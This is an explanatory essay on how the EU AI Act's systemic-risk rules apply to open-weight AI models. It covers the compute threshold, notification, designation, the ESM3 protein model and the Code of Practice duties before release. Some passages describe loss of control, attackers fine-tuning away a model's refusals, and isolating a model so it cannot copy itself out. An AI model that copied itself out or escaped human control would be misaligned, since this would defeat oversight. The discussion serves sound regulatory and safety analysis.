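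It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3 passes the threshold. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share, it has about 90 billion active parameters and would pass the threshold after training on roughly 19 trillion tokens, a little more than K2's 15.5 trillion. That share is a guess, and a lower one would put K3 well below the threshold. But the estimate shows how close developers of open-weight models have come to the threshold, even with designs that save compute.

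### Notifying before training starts

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. For an original developer, only the 10^25 threshold currently triggers this duty.

The Commission expects providers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run. If the company with 10,000 chips finishes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training begins in April and it does not plan to release the weights until the autumn. The Commission would then have several months to ask questions while the company still holds the only copy of the weights.

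If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track the model's compute during training and throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. For example, if a company publishes a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then releases three improved versions that each take another 4 × 10^23, the third brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. By then, the weights of the first version, which the Commission considers part of the same model, are already public.

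A late crossing like this gives the Commission much less warning. Article 52 does not require a provider to wait for an answer, or even for the two weeks to pass, before it releases a model. If a final round of training pushes a model over the compute threshold, the provider could publish the weights a few days later and notify the Commission after that, too late for the notification to influence the release. The provider would have to show that it had not delayed and could not have foreseen the result, and it would still have to carry out the risk assessment and meet the other duties of a systemic-risk provider.

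The notification must contain the information that shows the model meets the condition. For the compute threshold, the guidelines ask in particular for:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information

Neither Article 52 nor this part of the guidelines requires the provider to say whether it intends to publish the weights. This is surprising, because recital 112 justifies early notification partly by the difficulty of enforcing the rules after an open-source release. The Commission can ask the provider, but requiring every notification to state the planned form of release would be simpler.

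The Commission expected providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August. Older models have a later deadline. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so it appears to have until August 2027 to notify the Commission, about three years after the model became publicly available to download.

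If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics, and the provider bears the burden of proof.

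The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Because a provider usually notifies before training, it often has no finished model to test. It can instead submit forecasts, such as benchmark results predicted from smaller models of the same design. The European Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, including the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle. The Commission will then apply a demanding standard, checking whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

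The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and explicitly rejects using a fixed level of capability. This helps providers of models just over the compute threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the best in 2023, but its provider could probably show today that other models are much more capable. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the same argument would be weaker for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

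A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed, and they exclude arguments based on safeguards, whether the provider has already built them or only plans to. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of the provider's duty to reduce those risks.

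This rule treats open and closed models alike, so a provider can't cite the filters on a closed model's website or the refusals trained into an open model's weights. For open weights the rule is plainly right, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. The rule is stricter on closed models, because their providers keep control of the filters, but those providers could still change or remove them after the Commission had exempted the model.

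Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties, so a provider has to carry out its evaluations and risk assessment while it waits for the Commission's decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond and inspect the file. The final decision must include reasons.

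Even if the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially wrong or incomplete. For example, if a company persuades the Commission with a forecast of mediocre benchmark results and the finished model does far better, the company must report this, and the Commission can reverse its decision. With open weights, this should happen before release, because new safeguards would not reach existing copies.

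### What is known about notifications

It is unclear how many notifications the Commission has received. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list, and the Commission's web page for the article links to the guidelines but not to a list.

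The missing list of systemic-risk models is mainly a transparency problem for closed models, but for open-weight models it also affects other developers. A company that wants to retrain Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3 needs to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model, because the rules for its own version depend on that. The company could usually tell from the training token count, but without it, it has to ask the original provider.

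The number of notifications should be growing. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. In its older Q&A, the Commission counted only "a handful of companies" as developers of systemic-risk models.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under a power in the original law. Parliament and the member states cannot rewrite it, but under Article 97 either can block it by objecting within three months, or extend that period by another three. The Commission can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute.

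Most of the pressure to change the threshold has come from those who want it higher. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which led to the Digital Omnibus.

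In February 2026, the Commission's list of priorities for the year included the review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk, among other items, down the list. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25.

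Article 51(3) mentions two developments that could justify changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford that much compute, so the threshold no longer identifies only the leading developers, which is a reason to raise it.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind those as they improve. The AI Office also has limited staff, and supervising dozens of middling models would leave it less time for the few at the frontier.

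The case against raising the threshold is strongest for open-weight models. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become less dangerous because a better model exists, and its provider cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, and so would the planned model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the planned model's developer chose a licence such as Apache 2.0 and met the other conditions, the model would qualify for the open-source exemption and the developer could publish the weights without notifying anyone. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to find out about it.

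A separate, lower notification threshold for open-weight models would avoid this problem. Developers above it would report their compute and release plans, and the heavier duties would apply only above the higher threshold. Article 51(3) probably does not allow this, because it lets the Commission change the threshold for high-impact capabilities but does not mention a duty to notify without the systemic-risk classification. The two-step rule would therefore need an amendment to the Act.

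## Designating models that the threshold misses

No compute threshold catches every capable model, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training. Mixture-of-experts designs and distillation can keep a model's compute count low, and better algorithms and cleaner data yield more capability per operation. Developers of open-weight models commonly use all of these techniques.

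The Act lets the European Commission designate individual models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as systemic-risk models. *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it.

### How well compute predicts capability

Compute predicts a model's average performance fairly well but its specific abilities much less well. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) used the results of smaller models to forecast those of models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. The error on individual tasks is more relevant here because regulators worry about particular abilities, such as finding security holes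 in software.

The relationship also shifts over time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their data end in 2023. If that pace has continued, a level that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take far less in December 2026, 28 months later:

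10^25 ÷ 2^(28/8) ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

Even at the slow end of the interval, the result is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below the threshold. It took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%), and DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher on a set of 500 competition maths problems (90.2% against 73.8%).

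Distillation can produce even larger jumps on narrow tasks. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. Pre-training the original 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tuning added very little.

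Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the threshold may miss small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch compute-heavy models that society hardly depends on.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. A developer can easily estimate compute before training, but can only benchmark a finished model, perhaps days before uploading the weights. This difference in timing is a strong reason to keep a compute threshold for open-weight models. But the threshold is a rough filter, so it needs an effective second step.

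The Commission is studying alternatives. Its Joint Research Centre has published six reports on the subject, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. This work has not yet led to a new criterion in the Act.

### What starts a designation

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. Providers of these models don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the models itself. Some leads may come from outside the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

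*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The panel has at most 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of model providers. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but a simple majority of the whole panel must approve it, which means 31 votes if the panel has 60 members.

*Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect either of two things:

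- the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- the model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51

Article 52(4), which lets the Commission designate models, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This makes little practical difference, since the Commission could designate a model on its own initiative after reading an alert of the other kind.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand corrective steps. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. It can also ask the panel for more evidence, and the two weeks then start only when that evidence arrives. The deadline does not apply to designation, which could take months.

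Open weights make the panel's work easier, because its members can download a model and test it without anyone's permission. They depend on the AI Office for internal information about any model, open or closed. At least a third of the panel must support a request for this information, and the Office can refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate.

However, the panel can test an open-weight model this way only after its release. Before then, it is unlikely to know about a model below the threshold. Experts who spend weeks testing a model on their own initiative also apparently do so for free, because the European Commission pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

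### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities (Prighter, *Annex XIII*).

| Criterion | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | None, although anyone can now check it |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | None |
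| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | None |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type | Small, since others can add new types of input |
| (e) Benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Large, since anyone can retrain the model or connect it to tools |
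| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Large, but downloads are hard to count as registered users |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Large, with the same counting problem |

The annex does not say how much each criterion counts or set a minimum score, so the Commission has to make an overall judgement. A model could qualify on its benchmark results alone, or because a very large number of businesses use it.

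The user counts work much better for closed models than for open ones. The presumption applies if 10,000 European companies buy access to a closed model through its developer's API. But the developer of an open-weight model may have no registered users, even if 50,000 companies download the model and run it on their own servers. Hosting companies register their customers, and the Commission could reasonably count those, but it would have to collect the figures from every host.

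During the 2023 negotiations, a compromise text from the Council of the EU proposed two numerical thresholds for systemic risk, one for compute and one for reach, measured by the number of business users. The final Act kept only the compute threshold in Article 51 and moved the number of users to the annex.

Annex XIII does not list the release of a model's weights as a criterion. The Commission can consider it indirectly, under criterion (e), by testing how a model performs once someone has removed its refusals and given it tools. It could also add weight release as a criterion, because Article 52(4) allows it to update the annex by delegated act. Recital 111 supports this to some extent, since it allows thresholds and benchmarks to take account of how a model will reach the market. Adding the criterion would probably not require an amendment to the Act, unlike creating a separate notification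 threshold for open-weight models.

### The decision and its consequences

Article 52 does not mention a hearing before designation. In its guidelines, the Commission promises one only when it plans to reject a provider's arguments against classification. But it bases that promise on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them. A designation is such a measure, so the provider should be able to see the Commission's case and respond. The Commission must also give reasons for its decision.

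If the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, its provider takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model was above the threshold and the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from when the model met the condition for systemic risk, so the provider may already have broken several of them by the time of the designation.

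A provider whose model was designated despite being below the threshold can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months. For example, if the Commission designates an open-weight model on 1 October 2027, the provider can first request reassessment on 1 April 2028. If the Commission upholds the designation on 1 June, the provider must wait until 1 December to ask again.

The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong would instead have to challenge it before the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

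The provider of an open-weight model can probably do little by its own efforts to create new reasons for reassessment. The provider of a closed model could remove a dangerous ability and show the Commission the result, but an open-weight provider could only publish a safer version while the old one remained available. Its most promising argument would be that other developers' models have become more capable than its own.

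Designated models then belong on the public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, unless confidentiality prevents it.

### No known alert, designation or list

As of early December 2026, there were no confirmed reports that the panel had issued an alert or that the Commission had designated a model, and the Commission had not published a list. The known enforcement steps were requests for information, which Mätzler described on 2 December.

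The panel may still have sent an alert. Its rules require it to publish its members' names, its opinions and the conclusions of its hearings, subject to confidentiality, but they don't expressly mention alerts. The list would make a designation harder to keep secret.

The panel's late start is one reason for the lack of activity. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 to August 2026, when providers had duties but the Commission lacked its full powers. The Commission did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that period (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

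By the end of July, the panel had met once and the AI Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. After six months, the panel may well not have had time to test a model thoroughly and agree on an alert. Lack of time will be a much weaker explanation if there is still no alert by the end of 2027.

### A standard that rises with the frontier

Even an active panel would face a problem with how the Act defines high-impact capabilities. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a model can fall below it without becoming any less dangerous.

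Suppose that in January 2027 a closed model becomes the first to break into well-defended company networks without human help. An open-weight model can do the same in May, and a second one can in January 2028, when the best closed models are far more capable. The provider of the second open-weight model could argue that its model is a year behind and lacks high-impact capabilities, even though anyone can download it and it has the same capability that alarmed governments a year earlier.

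The gap between open and closed models matters here. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months, but it looked only at cyber tasks. The gap in biology could be quite different.

A model four months behind the leader can still be among "the most advanced models", since the Act uses the plural and sets no maximum lag. The best open-weight models therefore probably meet the definition, or come close enough for the Commission to defend designating them. The definition is more likely to miss the next tier of open-weight models, which may reach the same dangerous level of capability a year or more after frontier models do.

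One argument for a moving standard is that a new model adds less risk once many others have the same ability and defenders have had time to prepare. A fixed standard would also put more and more ordinary models into the most heavily regulated class. But the argument about risk assumes that the earlier models were as easy to misuse as the new one. If they were all closed, their providers could monitor users and block dangerous requests. People can run an open-weight model without those controls, so the first one with the same ability can add a lot of risk even if it is released well after the closed models.

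Hacker and colleagues object more broadly to treating manipulation, discrimination or false outputs as systemic risks only when they come from the most advanced models, since weaker models can cause the same harms on a large scale.

### Whether "equivalent impact" closes the gap

Article 51(1)(b) may offer a way around the moving standard. As quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, it lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. How much this helps depends on what "impact" means.

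On a narrow reading, the power to designate models helps very little. If the bar for high-impact capabilities rises, the bar for anything equivalent to them rises too. Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that a model without those capabilities cannot pose systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the Annex XIII criteria as "deeply connected" to a definition based only on the most advanced models.

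On a broad reading, "impact" covers models that are behind the frontier but could do comparable harm. The wording supports this, because "or an impact" would add nothing if it meant the same as "capabilities". The definition of systemic risk also covers impact from foreseeable harm to public health or safety, as well as from reach. The European Commission wrote in its older Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that systemic risks come from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

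Recital 111 goes further by comparing the model with those "captured by the set threshold", which is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, this means a new open-weight model would qualify if it were equivalent to one trained with just over that amount of compute, however capable the most advanced models had become. This would keep dangerous models in the class, but it would also add a growing number of harmless ones, so the Commission would still need to identify a serious risk.

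The broad reading seems better, mainly because the narrow one makes the word "impact" redundant, but this is far from certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The Commission has not explained how it would measure equivalent impact, and the first provider it designates on this basis would have good reason to challenge the designation in court.

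### A hard case: the protein model ESM3

ESM3 is an AI model for proteins from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives it part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its biological function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins for vaccines and treatments.

It has three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the others are available only through an API with safety filters. The open version is free for academic research but its licence restricts commercial use, so it is open-weight but not free and open-source.

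*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the Act should cover ESM3 but in practice does not. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested, and cite researchers who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale says it left viral and toxin sequences out of the open version's training data, which should lower the risk further, although someone with the weights could train the model on such sequences.

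The legal argument starts from the fact that only a general-purpose AI model can be a systemic-risk model. This also applies to designation, because Article 51 and Annex XIII both refer to general-purpose models. The Commission cannot designate a specialised model that isn't general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

The Act's text does not settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can predict structures, generate sequences, label functions and improve existing designs, but all of these tasks concern proteins. Recital 98 supports including it, since it attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels). Recital 99 is evidence against including it, because its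 typical examples produce text, audio, images or video.

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But this doesn't prove that a model limited to proteins is general-purpose, because the phrase could equally refer to a language model that also reads DNA.

The guidelines give clearer reasons to exclude ESM3. Under their test, a general-purpose model must generate language, or images or video from text, but ESM3 generates strings of amino acids. The European Commission also lists models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the rules.

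But the guidelines are less restrictive than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. The language test is only indicative. They do not address paragraph 20, under which a model that fails the test can still, exceptionally, be general-purpose if it is general and capable enough. The weather example also depends on the model being able to do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission could therefore include ESM3 without contradicting its guidelines, but it would have to explain why a model confined to one field of science is general.

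There is also a problem with the paper's compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion training tokens to the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which they say exceeds the 10^23 test by an order of magnitude. The standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small open version would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach the paper's compute figure, which fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. The open version therefore probably fails both the compute and language parts of the Commission's test and would depend entirely on the exception in paragraph 20.

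The claim that the Act cannot cover ESM3 is therefore too strong, and the paper's own proposals weaken it. The first proposal is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), which needs no change to the law. Most of the obstacle comes from the guidelines, which the Commission can revise by itself. The rest comes from the Act's undefined phrase "significant generality", whose meaning only the Court of Justice can settle.

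Qureshi and colleagues would combine designation with revised guidelines, which could, for example, test whether a model performs many distinct tasks within one specialised field. This seems the most practical option, provided the Commission keeps a minimum compute threshold to avoid covering every small scientific model. Amending the Act to allow designation of models that are not general-purpose would be more reliable but much slower. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. Those controls generally exempt software already in the public domain, so they might do little to restrict published weights.

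Whichever option the Commission chose, it would come late for the open version of ESM3, which has been available to download since 2024. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical way to reduce the risk from such a model. EvolutionaryScale could still restrict access to its two larger versions and to future models, but not to the copies of the small open version that people already have.

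## What the provider must do before publishing the weights

The provider of an open-weight model can correct it for everyone only until the upload, so most of the Act's safety duties have to take effect before then. Article 55(1), reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
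- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity

The article sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not require a provider to get permission for a release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, turning the four duties into ten commitments. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can use other methods, but the chapter is the best available guide to what the AI Office will accept.

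### The framework and the deadlines

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages the risks of its models. In it, the company must define levels of risk, the safeguards it would add at each level, and who is responsible for what. The company must also estimate there when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

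The company must confirm the framework by getting the necessary internal approvals. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If the company with 10,000 chips notifies the Commission on 15 March 2027 and plans to publish the weights on 1 October, it must confirm the framework by 12 April.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Latest date in the example |
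|---|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 19 April |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | 1 October |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release | 1 October |
| Give it the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later | 22 October |

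The two-week rule matters most when a final round of training pushes a model over the compute threshold shortly before release. The signatory would then have to write a framework and wait two weeks, unless it already had one from an earlier model.

### Four risks that every signatory must examine

The Code specifies four systemic risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much more harmful.
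- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents or concentration of power. For each systemic risk it finds, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

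Samwald and colleagues list release strategies and the ease of removing guardrails among the possible sources of risk. A developer that publishes its weights therefore needs to consider scenarios in which a criminal group downloads them, trains the model to stop refusing requests and runs it on its own machines. Publishing the weights would also make a loss of control harder to stop, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. Publication is not in itself a loss of control, since each user can still switch off their own copy.

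### Testing the model without its safeguards

The Code requires the provider to give its testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testing a finished product with its refusals and filters in place is a poor way to assess the risks of an open-weight model. Testers often receive a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing any.

The testers must then draw out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could. Testing a helpful-only version is not enough for an open release if attackers could add specialised knowledge by fine-tuning. To test for biological risks, for example, the provider may need to fine-tune the model on biology papers and give it laboratory-planning tools.

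The provider writes the scenarios that determine how far this testing must go, so it largely decides how thoroughly to test its own model. If it imagines an amateur with one rented GPU, it can stop after modest fine-tuning, but a scenario with a well-funded group requires much more.

The tests must also match the way people will use the model, including the software and tools around it. The provider has to consider uses it knows from similar models, unless it can rule them out for its own model. The provider of an open-weight model can rarely rule out a use, so it should test with the most capable agent software it knows of.

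Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That may be enough time to assess a model's current abilities, but users can keep improving an open model for years. The provider must include a safety margin for later improvements, but the Code does not specify how large it should be.

### Comparing the results with risk tiers

For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider explains in its framework which tiers it considers acceptable and with what safeguards.

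Suppose a company defines three tiers of cyberattack capability for its models. A tier 1 model can find simple flaws in small programs. A tier 2 model can break into a poorly defended company network without human help, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended one. In tests, the company's new model refuses nearly all requests for attacks, but a version without refusals reaches tier 2.

Once the company publishes the weights, it can't rely on refusals, filters or account bans to argue that tier 2 is acceptable, as it could if it kept the model closed. The Code requires the safety margin to allow for people circumventing or deactivating safeguards. For an open release, a sensible margin treats every easily removable safeguard as absent, so the company would have to judge the model by the result without refusals.

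### Which safeguards last

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider will release the model. The table lists the chapter's main examples and adds what would happen to each after an open release.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Remains in effect until someone trains the model on the missing material |
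| Training the model to refuse requests | Remains until someone trains the refusals away |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works only on services whose operators choose to use it |
| Access for vetted users only | Ends |
| Holding back the weights at first | Ends |
| Safety tools for other developers | Help only those who use them |
| Strong mathematical guarantees about behaviour | Probably don't cover modified versions |

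Removing dangerous training data is the most promising of these for an open release, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and skill than removing the model's refusals. Filtering the data can also remove useful knowledge, since a biology paper that could help an attacker may also help people develop vaccines.

The Code mentions not publishing the weights "initially" as a form of staged access. A developer could offer the model through an API for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. This is probably the best protection available to an open developer, but it only catches misuse that shows up through an API. The API's filters and bans may keep the most determined attackers from revealing what they would do with the weights.

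Offering the model through an API in the EU places it on the market, so the first Model Report is due then, even if the weights come out months later. Publishing the weights changes what people can do with the model, which very likely requires an updated report. If publication counts as a "deliberate change to a model", the provider must finish the update and a new risk assessment before publishing. The Code doesn't address this case, and a provider could argue that the model has not changed. But that reading would let the provider publish the weights based on a risk assessment that assumed it controlled access.

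### External evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model and give them enough access, information and time to do so properly. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions.

One exception to the outside evaluation requirement applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That uncertainty should weigh heavily for an open release.

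The other applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also not present materially different risk scenarios or have other known differences that would materially increase the risk.

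A provider can use another company's model as the reference only if it knows enough about that model. Open weights provide some of this information, but not details of the training data or safety work. In practice, most providers will compare a new model with their own earlier ones.

An open developer should be careful about using a closed model as the reference. Suppose a company has sold API access to a model for a year without trouble and now wants to publish the weights of a slightly weaker one. The new model would pass on benchmark scores, but it would lack the older model's filters and monitoring. That difference could materially increase the risk, in which case the exception doesn't apply.

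### Security until release, and the relief for weaker models

Weights need to be secured even when the provider plans to publish them, because the risk assessment might lead it to decide against publishing. If a thief copies the weights before the assessment is finished, the provider no longer controls whether they are released.

The provider must at least protect the model against insiders and outside criminals. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The measures it lists include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and isolation of the model so that it can't copy itself to outside systems.

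These duties end when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. If a provider publishes one version and keeps a more capable one private, it should continue protecting the private one, although the Code does not state this explicitly.

Samwald and colleagues also exempt a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A model that only equals the best downloadable one is not exempt. The exemption presumably exists because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

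The exemption has two weaknesses. It does not specify how to compare capabilities, and a model might be worse than Kimi K3 overall but better at designing pathogens. It is safer for a provider to claim the exemption only if its model is inferior for each of the specified risks. The exemption also applies to closed providers, who can drop these security measures for their weaker models each time someone publishes a more capable open-weight model.

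Article 55(1)(d) itself contains no such exemption. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to comply, so a signatory can reasonably rely on it. But a court could interpret "adequate" cybersecurity more strictly.

The exemption covers only the security requirements. A provider whose model is weaker than one already available still has to evaluate its model, assess the risks and write a Model Report. The Code also does not expressly allow a provider to discount a risk because someone else has already published an equally dangerous model. The provider could include that argument in its own criteria for acceptable risk, but would have to defend it to the AI Office.

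### The Model Report

The provider puts its findings into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model and its training, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards and their limits, and any reports by outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must add at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can check the results against what the model produced.

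The most important part of the report is the provider's detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be a new fine-tuning method that greatly improves the model's ability to hack. If that happened, the provider would have to update the report.

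The report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. The second figure matters more for an open release. If the two are far apart, officials should ask why the provider expects the safeguards to last.

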